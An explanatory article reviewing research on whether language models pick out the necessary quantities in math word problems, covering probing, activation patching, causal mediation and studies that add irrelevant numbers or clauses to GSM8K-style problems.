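# Whether language models know which quantities matter in a math problem, and how to test it

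## What it means for a language model to know which quantities matter

A word problem is a math problem told in ordinary language. The solver has to extract the numbers and the relations between them from the text, and usually only some of the numbers matter to the answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve school-level word problems with few errors. Researchers have spent several years trying to find out whether the models identify the quantities that the answer depends on or use some simpler method that happens to give the same answer.

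A small example shows why correct answers cannot settle whether a model knows which quantities matter. A shop has 14 red pens and 6 blue pens, and it sells 5 of the red pens at 3 dollars each. How much money does the shop receive? The answer is 15 dollars. The 5 and the 3 are *necessary quantities* because nobody can answer the question without knowing or computing them. The 14 and the 6 are *distractors*, numbers the answer does not depend on.

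A program that ignores the story and multiplies the last two numbers in it also outputs 15. If the 14 is changed to 20, the correct answer and the program's output both stay at 15, and if the 5 is changed to 4, both become 12. Varying the numbers in this way would not expose the program, but changing the question can. If the problem asks how many red pens are left, the necessary quantities are now the 14 and the 5, and the answer is 14 − 5 = 9, but the program still outputs 15. The tester has to choose the new question carefully, because the number of pens left altogether is 14 + 6 − 5, which is also 15.

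Real solvers have behaved much like this program. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, trained three solvers of that period normally and then deleted the question from every test problem. The best solver still got 77.7% right on one standard collection and 64.4% on another, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% when the question was included. A stripped-down network with no information about word order did nearly as well on the easier collection. It often put all its weight on a single word. For example, it multiplied when a problem gave 3 letters delivered at "every" house and 8 houses, but it also multiplied when the problem gave 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and answered that there were 72 houses.

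The solvers may have got some of those problems right without seeing the question by sensibly guessing it, since a two-sentence story often has one obvious question. They were also small, specialised networks, so their behaviour is poor evidence about the models of 2026. But the test is still flawed for newer models, because if the question is predictable from the story, accuracy can't show whether a solver takes the question into account.

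### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) write in *KisMATH* of models' "awareness" of relationships between mathematical entities. Here too, the word means information that a model holds and uses, with no claim about conscious experience. Even in this limited sense, it covers four different findings.

| Finding | What would show it on the pen problem | What it leaves open |
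|---|---|---|
| Responsive | The answer stays at 15 when 14 becomes 20, drops to 12 when 5 becomes 4, and becomes 9 when the question asks for the red pens left | How the model gets there, and what it would do under changes nobody tried |
| Represented | A simple classifier can tell from the model's internal numbers that the 5 and the 3 are necessary and the 14 and the 6 are not | Whether the rest of the computation depends on that information |
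| Used | Altering that internal information changes the answer in the predicted way | Whether the same mechanism serves other problems, and whether the model would describe it |
| Reported | The model writes that the number of blue pens is irrelevant | Whether the calculation went the way the text describes |

The multiplying program responds to every change in the numbers, but nothing in it marks a quantity as necessary. Conversely, a model might contain the information that the blue pens are irrelevant and still add them in, because the part of the network that does the sum does not use that information. A model that does use such information must represent it somehow, but possibly in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

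A model's reports about itself are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the weakest. When asked how it added two numbers, Anthropic's model Claude describes carrying the one. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, a popular account of research on the model, Claude computes the sum along parallel approximate paths that look nothing like carrying. It learned to explain addition from human text and learned separately how to add. A model that writes "the 6 blue pens do not matter" may likewise be reproducing what good solutions tend to contain.

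### Dependency graphs

Drawing the problem as a *dependency graph* gives "necessary" an exact meaning. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow runs to it from each quantity used to compute it. In the pen problem, arrows run from "red pens sold" and "price" to "money taken", and from "red pens at the start" and "red pens sold" to "red pens left". The necessary quantities are the one the question asks for and every quantity that can be reached from it by following the arrows backwards.

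This shows that whether a quantity is a distractor depends on the question. The 14 is connected to the rest of the graph, but the amount of money does not depend on it. A new question changes which part of the graph matters without changing the graph.

Drawing the arrows can require knowledge that the text does not supply. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generate problems from such graphs in *Physics of Language Models*. In one example they give, Bob has three times more fruits than Alice, who has 3 apples, 4 eggs and 2 bananas. To recognize the eggs as a distractor, a reader must know that eggs are not fruits. Ye and colleagues also distinguish relations that the text states from ones that the reader must infer. For example, if a problem says that every classroom has X chairs and there are Y classrooms, the reader must infer that the total number of chairs is X times Y.

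Some researchers draw the graph from a worked solution instead of from the problem. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for arithmetic word problems. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is one in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.) This is a drawback when studying whether a model knows which quantities matter, because the graph may leave out a distractor that isn't mentioned in the solution.

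### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words, numbers, or pieces of them, and uses the tokens so far to compute probabilities for the next one. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which a series of *layers* revises one after another. The list after a given layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer.

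Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as two additions:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$. The first addition, *attention*, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens available to it and adds a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. The second addition comes from a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Because each layer adds to what is already there, information from an early layer can persist to the last layer even if no later layer uses it.

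In a model that generates text from left to right, the hidden states at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The question in the pen problem comes last, so the hidden states at the token "14" are identical whether the question is about money or leftover pens. They therefore cannot encode that the 14 is a distractor. That information can first appear at the tokens of the question, and an experimenter who looks only at the number tokens will measure, at best, how well the story predicts the question.

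Most models also write out a step-by-step solution before they answer. Each token of this *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, becomes input for the tokens that follow, so it can greatly affect the accuracy of the answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model of 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write the full solution first, compared with 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. The 5 in the pen problem can therefore affect the answer either directly from the problem text or through a written line such as "5 × 3 = 15".

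### Reading and altering the internal states

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. The experimenter collects many problems, records the hidden state $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer and token, labels each example with the property of interest, and fits

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_{\ell} + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the learned numbers and $g$ turns the result into a prediction such as "necessary" or "not necessary". Good accuracy on fresh problems shows that a weighted sum is enough to recover the property from that hidden state.

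*Activation patching* alters the computation. The experimenter runs the model on two versions of a problem, copies hidden states from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue from there. Barez and colleagues define the effect on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $S$ is the set of places patched, $\tilde{h}_S$ the values copied in, $f$ the model, and $M$ a score such as how strongly the model favours 15 over 12. A large effect shows that the states at those places carry something that the output depends on.

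Determining what these states carry is harder and depends on how the two versions are chosen. Suppose the question is about the money in the first run and the red pens left in the second, and copying the states at the end of the question from the second run into the first changes the answer from 15 to 9. The patch may have carried over the selection of quantities, "subtract the pens sold from the starting stock", or the finished number 9. To tell these apart, the second run should use different numbers, say 20 red pens of which the shop sells 4. If the patched model then outputs 9, it has applied the new selection to the first run's numbers, 14 and 5. If it outputs 16, the patch carried over the result.

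*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, contains a real case of this mix-up. It used patching to look for the carried one in a Llama model doing two-digit addition, with pairs of sums in which only one sum had a carry. Patching seemed to locate the carry at the last token in the middle layers. But in those pairs, the carry was correlated with the tens digit of the result. The method failed completely on random pairs, which removed that correlation, so the patch had probably been moving the tens digit.

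*Steering* adds a vector to the hidden states instead of copying in states from another run: $\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average hidden state over one kind of example minus the average over another, which here could be money questions minus leftover questions. If adding $v$ reliably shifts the answers as expected, the direction of $v$ influences the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that such vectors can fail on other tasks or models, and that steering can work through unintended pathways, so a success does not by itself explain how the model normally does the task.

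*Attention suppression* stops later tokens from drawing information from chosen earlier ones. Saha and colleagues apply it in every layer at once, which cuts the chosen tokens off from the rest of the computation. On the pen problem, a model that relies on the right quantities should keep its answer when the experimenter blocks the 14 and the 6, and lose it when they block the 5. The method shows whether an output depends on information from the chosen tokens, but not how the model uses that information.

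### Direct and indirect effects

A *mediator* is an intermediate step through which a cause affects an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin. Pearl defines the direct effect as the change in recovery if each patient got the drug but took the same amount of aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change in recovery if each patient did not get the drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

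The definitions fit the pen problem if the cause is the number of pens sold, the outcome $Y$ is the model's final answer, and the mediator $Z$ is its written solution. Let $x^*$ be the original problem with 5 pens sold and $x$ the altered one with 4. Then:

$$\text{total effect} = Y_{x} - Y_{x^*} = 12 - 15 = -3,$$
$$\text{direct effect} = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_{x}} - Y_{x^*}.$$

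To measure the direct effect, the experimenter shows the model the problem with 4 pens and the old solution, "5 × 3 = 15". To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps 5 pens in the problem and changes the solution to "4 × 3 = 12". A model that copies the result of its written solution has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −3. If the written solution has no influence on the model's answer, the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is 0.

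The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. If a model answers 12 whenever a 4 appears in the problem or the solution, each effect is −3, and so is the total. If it answers 12 only when a 4 appears in both, each effect is 0, but the total is still −3. A zero indirect effect is therefore weaker evidence against a mediator than it seems.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models, with single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) as the mediators. They studied gender bias and found that the direct and indirect effects added up approximately to the total, which surprised them because the system is so nonlinear. They also note an advantage over medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A model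 can run on both versions of a sentence, and on any mixture of the two. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) explains that any node between input and output in a network's computation can be a mediator, like the aspirin. Patching hidden states from the 4-pen run into the 5-pen run measures the indirect effect that passes through those states.

### What a successful probe leaves unproved

A probe is a second model, trained after the first has finished learning, on labels the first never had to produce. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method's main weakness to this separation, because a probe's accuracy measures a correlation between hidden states and a property but does not show whether the first model uses that property to make predictions. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value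 in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the hidden states.

How well a probe can read a quantity may differ, in either direction, from how much the model relies on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision models that count objects in a picture. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits hidden states into component features and deletes some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model used flipped the output far more than deleting the same number of features that only the probe used.

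One remedy is to turn the probe into an intervention. If $w$ is the direction that the probe relies on, the experimenter can remove it from the hidden state,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and check whether the model gets worse at its task. A clear drop is evidence of use, provided the erasure did not damage other information along with it. No drop proves little, as Barez and colleagues note, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

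An experimenter has to be sure that the probe found something in the model before asking whether the model uses it. Each of the usual controls rules out one other explanation for the probe's high accuracy.

In a test with *shuffled labels*, the experimenter assigns "necessary" and "not necessary" at random and retrains the probe. A probe that still scores well is memorising its training examples. The result worth reporting is therefore the difference between the probe's accuracy on real and shuffled labels, which researchers call selectivity. Linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more elaborate ones, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

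An *untrained model* has the same layers as the trained model, but with random numbers in place of learned ones. Its hidden states still contain a lot of information about the input words, which probes can use. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained models, the architecture is passing the input along and training has added nothing that the probe can detect.

The *text-only baseline* predicts the property from surface features, such as which words occur, without using the hidden states. It is the most important baseline for necessary quantities because word problems are so regular. If the necessary numbers come last in eight problems out of ten, a classifier that uses only position will be right most of the time, and so will a probe that has learned only position. Zhong and colleagues use two baselines of this type, a count of the words and a version in which the model is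 given a single statement without the rest of the problem.

A probe that beats all three controls shows that training gave the model readable information about which quantities are necessary, beyond what the surface of the text provides. The model might still not use that information.

### GSM8K

Most of the experiments draw on one collection, GSM8K, short for "grade school math". Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2021 with about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Human writers composed each problem along with a solution in plain language. The problems take between two and eight steps and need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division; a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In a typical one, quoted by Ye and colleagues, Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars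 and her grandparents twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? (Five dollars.)

GSM8K was hard for language models when it appeared, but it no longer is. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the accuracy of leading models at about 95% and the share of faulty problems at about 5%. In one faulty problem, a farmer's ten stalls become twenty halfway through. Models also made mistakes on the problems that remained after cleaning, so faulty problems don't explain all of their errors. A difference of two or three percentage points between accuracies on GSM8K may come from faulty problems. Ye and colleagues also raise the ongoing concern that models have seen the test problems, or near copies of them, in training.

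GSM8K has a more basic limitation for studying necessary quantities, which is that its problems seem to contain few numbers the answer doesn't need. Every number in Betty's problem is used to reach the answer. The same is true of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, except for a remark that Mrs. Lim milks her cows "twice a day". If those samples are typical, a model could do well on the unaltered problems by assuming that every number in the text should be used.

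## Changing the numbers and adding irrelevant ones

The simplest way to test whether a model identifies the necessary quantities is to edit the problem and see how the model's answer changes. A tester can change numbers that the correct answer depends on or add numbers that don't affect it. Neither edit requires access to the model's hidden states, so both also work on commercial models. Removing a necessary number instead tests whether the model notices that the problem has no answer.

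### Sensitivity and robustness

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) formalize number changes in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. They divide a word problem into the numbers $N$, the operations $O$ that the story requires, and the wording $S$, which is everything in the text that doesn't affect the operations. The operations and the numbers together determine the correct answer $G$. The model's answer is $R$.

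```
S  wording -------------------------------+

v
O  operations ---> G  correct answer ---> R  model's answer
                   ^                      ^
N  numbers --------+----------------------+
```

In a good solver, the numbers affect $R$ only through $G$, and the wording does not affect $R$ at all. The direct arrows from $N$ and $S$ to $R$ represent unwanted influences, such as a tendency to answer 10 whenever the problem contains a 5. The operations may also influence $R$ directly, but text edits cannot isolate that influence because changing the operation also changes some of the words.

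The correct answer is a mediator in Pearl's sense, although it is a fact about the problem, not part of the model. To hold it fixed, the tester chooses new numbers that give the same result. In one pair, a school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each in the original problem and 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each in the edited one, so the total is 130 both times. If the model's answer changes, the numbers must have affected it by some route other than the correct answer. In another pair, Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends in the original problem and 35 candies among 5 friends in the edited one. The correct answer changes from 3 candies each to 7, so the model's answer should change too.

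Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, $P'$ the probabilities afterwards, and $\delta$ a measure of how far apart they are. The total and direct effects of the numbers are averages over many edits:

$$\text{TCE}(N \text{ on } R) = \mathbb{E}_{n' \sim P(N)}\,[\delta(P, P')], \qquad \text{DCE}(N \to R) = \mathbb{E}_{n' \sim P(N \mid G)}\,[\delta(P, P')].$$

The direct effect differs only in drawing its new numbers $n'$ from those that leave $G$ unchanged. The simplest $\delta$ is 1 if the model's top answer changes and 0 otherwise. With this $\delta$, the direct effect is the share of result-preserving edits, like the one to the school, that change the model's answer. A model is *robust* if this share is low. It is *sensitive* if the total effect is high, meaning that its answer changes when the correct answer does.

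Robustness and sensitivity need to be measured together, because a model that always answers 10 is perfectly robust and one that answers at random is highly sensitive, though neither is solving the problem. The useful measure is the gap between how much a model responds to changes that should affect the answer and how much it responds to changes that shouldn't. When Stolfo and colleagues deleted the question from their problems, this gap closed almost completely, as expected when a model can only guess.

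They tested thirteen models, from the smallest GPT-2 to versions of GPT-3, on 437 problem templates with two numbers. Each problem ended in an unfinished sentence such as "The number of classrooms that the school has is", so the model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The small GPT-2 models hardly reacted to either kind of edit. For GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, the two measures disagreed. Their top answers changed almost as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. But on a second $\delta$, the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, their total effects were 30 and 1,000 times their direct effects. The measures can disagree because the probability of the correct answer can rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, while the model still gives a different answer.

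The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models were the first to show a clear gap between the two effects. One of them, Davinci-003, changed its answer after only 17% of the result-preserving edits to two-number problems, but after 87% of those to three-number problems. Size was not the only factor, since LLaMA with 7 billion parameters had a wider gap than the larger GPT-NeoX (9.0 points against 5.2).

These results are out of date because current models solve such problems easily, but the design has a limitation that applies to better models too. Every number in the school and candy problems is necessary, so they don't test whether a solver can select the relevant numbers. The program from the pen problem that multiplies the last two numbers would answer both versions of the school problem correctly. On multiplication problems of this type, its direct effect would be 0 and its total effect 1.

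Two years later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the numbers and names in GSM8K problems. They turned 100 problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models, which this time wrote out their reasoning. The score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original problems in training. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in 2025 that several of the differences are not statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows if the reply's assumptions are accepted.

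### One irrelevant sentence

Testing whether a model can select the relevant quantities requires a problem that contains something it should leave out. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, the solver has to work out how many more tickets Jeanne should buy if she has 5 and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The inserted sentence might say that Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day, or it might give somebody's shoe size.

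OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the edited ones. Inserted sentences related to the problem's topic lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than unrelated ones (to 80.7%). The size of the inserted number mattered less. Accuracy was 70.2% when it was close to the other numbers in the problem and 74.6% when it was far larger or smaller.

Shi and colleagues also report that the model answered correctly under every insertion they tried for only 6% of the base problems. This figure makes the model look less reliable than it is, because they tested about forty variants of each problem. A solver that made random errors on 7% of the variants would get a similar score.

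Individual errors show that a distractor can cause a mistake even when the model doesn't use it in the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost 8 dollars and last two months, so she spends 48 dollars a year. The inserted sentence says that her neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With a prompt that made it split the problem into smaller questions, the model treated the 10 as the life of a bar of soap and answered 960 dollars. With ordinary written reasoning, it didn't use the 10, but it answered 8 × 12 = 96 because it left out the fact that a bar lasts two months.

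Three measures each raised accuracy from a baseline of 72.4%. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised it to 77.8%, and including a distractor in a worked example raised it to 76.8%. Sampling twenty solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the twenty solutions was correct.

### Irrelevant clauses that invite a calculation

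Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote distractors that look relevant. They call these "NoOp" clauses because they require no operation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

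The table gives percentages of correct answers. The middle column comes from a separate experiment in which the added clauses were needed to solve the problem. For example, a problem about the price of a phone call gained a further price reduction and a discount on large bills.

| Model | Numbers and names changed | Two necessary clauses added | One NoOp clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
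| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, comes from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% with the NoOp clauses. Results from stronger models show more clearly that longer and harder problems cannot account for the effect of these clauses. GPT-4o lost 7 points when the problems gained two clauses it had to use, and 32 points when they gained one it had to ignore. o1-preview lost nothing in the first case and 15 points in the second.

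A control experiment in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of extra text from that of an extra number. Filler clauses without digits had no detectable effect on accuracy. Filler clauses with a number lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and 7 when it did not. NoOp clauses, which suggest an operation, lowered it by about twice as much as the filler with a number when the model wrote out its reasoning, and one and a half times as much when it did not.

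### More distractors and longer solutions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors. They generated problems from dependency graphs, as Ye and colleagues did. They drew a graph and fixed a solution of two to five steps, then attached up to fifteen quantities that the solution does not use. In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The solver must find the number of Meat Markets. The text also defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of these three quantities. The solver could compute this sum, but the answer does not depend on it.

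Because the graph is known, a program can check the written solution. *Path accuracy* is the share of solutions that include every necessary quantity and no others. *Step accuracy* also requires every calculation to be correct. Path accuracy measures fairly directly whether the model selects the necessary quantities, at least in what it writes.

On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Path accuracy fell similarly. Final-answer accuracy fell less, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the strict answer format that the models had learned from examples. Lucky guessing is another possible explanation. All calculations are modulo 5, so 4 × 4 gives 1, and a model that guesses among the five possible answers is right about one time in five.

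The results also need caution because accuracy was low from the start. GPT-4.1 failed on three problems in four with a single distractor present, probably more because of the odd arithmetic and all-or-nothing scoring than because of distraction. Yang and colleagues also fit a power law, in which the error rate grows with the number of distractors $m$ as $m^{\delta}$, and give $\delta \approx 0.49$ for Grok on five-step problems. That exponent would multiply the error rate by almost four between one distractor and fifteen. The step accuracies imply a rise from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, so they don't support the formula, although the downward trend in accuracy is well supported.

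### Results from 2026

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, compare kinds of distractor and kinds of model. They added distractors to two collections of school problems in Bangla, one of them a translation of GSM8K problems, and kept 3,685 edited problems after checks by GPT-4.1 and a native speaker. Their distractors fall into three types, which are easy to picture in the pen problem:

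- A *related entity* has its own quantity of the same thing. The shop next door has 9 red pens.
- An *orthogonal attribute* measures something the question does not ask about. Each pen is 14 centimeters long.
- A *null-effect event* changes nothing. The owner planned to give away 2 pens but decided against it.

Irrelevant numbers about related entities caused the most errors, with error rates from 46% to 94% depending on the type of model. The other two kinds of irrelevant number produced error rates from about 25% to over 80%. A model that computes with the neighboring shop's pens has usually picked the right kind of quantity but from the wrong shop.

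Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, but by less than the length of their solutions might suggest. On the translated GSM8K problems, distractors lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, from 76.8% to 54.3%, and that of Qwen 3 8B, a reasoning model, from 88.0% to 70.5%. Averaged over all the problems, Qwen wrote about 3,100 tokens per solution and Gemma about 600. Distractors made Qwen's solutions to the translated GSM8K problems about three quarters longer.

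Al Nazi and colleagues then had models write out a dependency graph that marks each quantity as a distractor or not. A separate program computes the answer from the graph. When Gemma 3 12B was given examples of this format but no training, distractors lowered its accuracy on the translated GSM8K problems by 12.7 points instead of 22.5, but its accuracy on the original problems also fell, to 60.4%. After training on the format, the model scored 78.4% without distractors and 64.0% with them, using about a ninth as many tokens as Qwen. Labeling every quantity therefore helps, but the model still gets many labels or calculations wrong.

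Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) found in *BanglaMATH* that distractors misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on Bangla school problems. Both models' accuracy rose by at least 6.5% when the problems were in English, so the language may inflate the losses from distractors.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, use whole problems as distractors. The prompt contains up to fifty short word problems in English, and the model must answer only the one repeated at the end, the target. A second test keeps the number of problems at ten and varies how similar the distractors are to the target. All the distractors need a different sequence of operations from the target, but the similar ones share its setting and, in the printed example, the main character's name. Each figure below is the percentage correct on 200 problems.

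| Model | Target alone | 49 other problems | 9 dissimilar problems | 9 similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 93.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.0 | 83.5 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 92.5 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.0 | 78.0 | 89.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 44.0 | 65.0 | 49.5 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models are much harder to distract. With the 49 other problems present, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 16.5 points and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 1.5, which is within the margin of error. Size is not the only factor, since Gemma 3 12B lost about as much as Qwen3 8B. For most of the models, nine similar problems did roughly as much harm as 49 mixed ones, so the amount of irrelevant text matters less than how easily the solver can confuse it with the target.

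Gupta and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each of ten problems, and average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.3%. This edit added no irrelevant information, but it lowered accuracy about as much as adding 49 extra problems did. When they mixed the sentences of different problems together, accuracy fell to 55.1%. A drop in accuracy after an edit therefore does not always mean that the model failed to recognise what is irrelevant.

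*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses even longer distractors: an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The largest drop the paper reports, 80%, is the relative fall in one 8-billion-parameter model's average over eleven tests. Most of those tests are on other subjects, so the figure does not measure the effect on mathematics. The average is also a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the worst results.

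The one purely mathematical test was AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7% on the clean problems and between 81% and 84% with each type of distractor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 93.0% to between 85% and 90%. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B fell from 82.7% to about 60% with every type, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% with the distractor made to resemble the question. AIME 2025 has only thirty problems, so the smaller differences amount to one or two problems. Lee and colleagues also found that, with distractors present, accuracy was lower when the reasoning was longer. This does not show that the length caused the errors, since models also tend to write more on problems that are harder for them.

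None of these 2026 studies covers the frontier models released later that year, and the results within the Qwen3 family suggest that those models would show smaller losses. The figures are therefore better evidence of which distractors cause errors than of how often the newest models fail.

### What a drop in accuracy means

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude from the NoOp results that models match patterns instead of reasoning. On this account, a model has seen many stories in which a phrase like "but five of them" came before a subtraction, so it subtracts without working out whether smaller kiwis still count toward the total. They observe that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. In another of their problems, the task is to find what Liam should pay "now" for some school supplies, given the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% cheaper last year.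 o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the NoOp clause. The models could have copied the correct steps, but accuracy hardly changed for the main models reported, although some weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of a deep flaw. But the result is hard to explain as pattern matching, because a solver that copied the nearest pattern should have done very well. Defenders of that explanation would have to say that the pattern "but five of them, so subtract" influences models more than eight examples they have just seen.

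A second interpretation is that the model is reasonably guessing what the problem's writer wants. Shi and colleagues point out that problems in exams and in most tests of language models contain only relevant information, and the worked examples in the original NoOp experiment came from GSM8K, where unneeded numbers seem to be rare. A solver used to this convention might understand the story and still conclude that the small kiwis are not supposed to count. Some of the NoOp problems encourage such a reading. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyers intend to give away 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins. The official answer, 60 dollars, ignores the donation. The models subtracted the donated items and answered 39, which a careful reader could defend because the condition is part of the question.

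Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on generated problems without distractors. It then solved 82% of new problems without distractors but only 36% of those with them. A copy trained on problems full of distractors solved 82% and 78%, respectively, so the first model's weakness came from its training data, not from a limit on what a network of that size can learn. Neither model did well on problems with more steps than it had seen in training. When these longer problems contained distractors, the model trained with distractors solved 19% of them.

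The guessing account cannot explain all the errors, however. Adding a plainly unrelated sentence, such as one giving a stranger's shoe size in a problem about the price of fairground rides, still lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 14 points. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information recovered only 5 of the 23 points lost, when it should have recovered most of them if the model had used the information only because it seemed expected to. And no sensible reading of the question about Liam's shopping gives an answer of $261.90.

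The third possibility is that the model gets most steps right and fails at one. o1-mini's solution to the kiwi problem fits this description, since it doubles Friday's number, makes one mistake, and then adds up the three days correctly. The finding that code-davinci-002 could nearly always produce a correct solution within twenty attempts also fits, because a model that was unable to leave out distractors would not do that.

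The path accuracies of Yang and colleagues suggest that the weak step, if there is one, is choosing the quantities. The small model trained without distractors failed on 64% of the problems that contained them. It left out a necessary quantity or used an unnecessary one in 59% of these problems, and chose the right quantities but miscalculated in 5%. But Maria's soap is a counterexample, because the model left the distractor out of its calculation and lost a necessary quantity instead.

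Comparing models with people would help to judge all three accounts. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the results of a grade-school student who understood the mathematics would not vary so much between versions of a problem, but they tested no students. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. If people also sometimes subtract the small kiwis, the error is weak evidence that a solver does not reason.

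### Why edits to the text cannot settle the dispute

Three models could all answer 185 to the kiwi problem for different reasons, one for each of the three accounts. The first has learned to associate "but five of them" with subtraction, and nothing inside it marks the five as necessary or unnecessary. The second contains the information that small kiwis are still kiwis, but it also infers that the writer wants them left out. The third contains the information that the five is unnecessary, but the part of the network that writes "88 − 5" does not use it.

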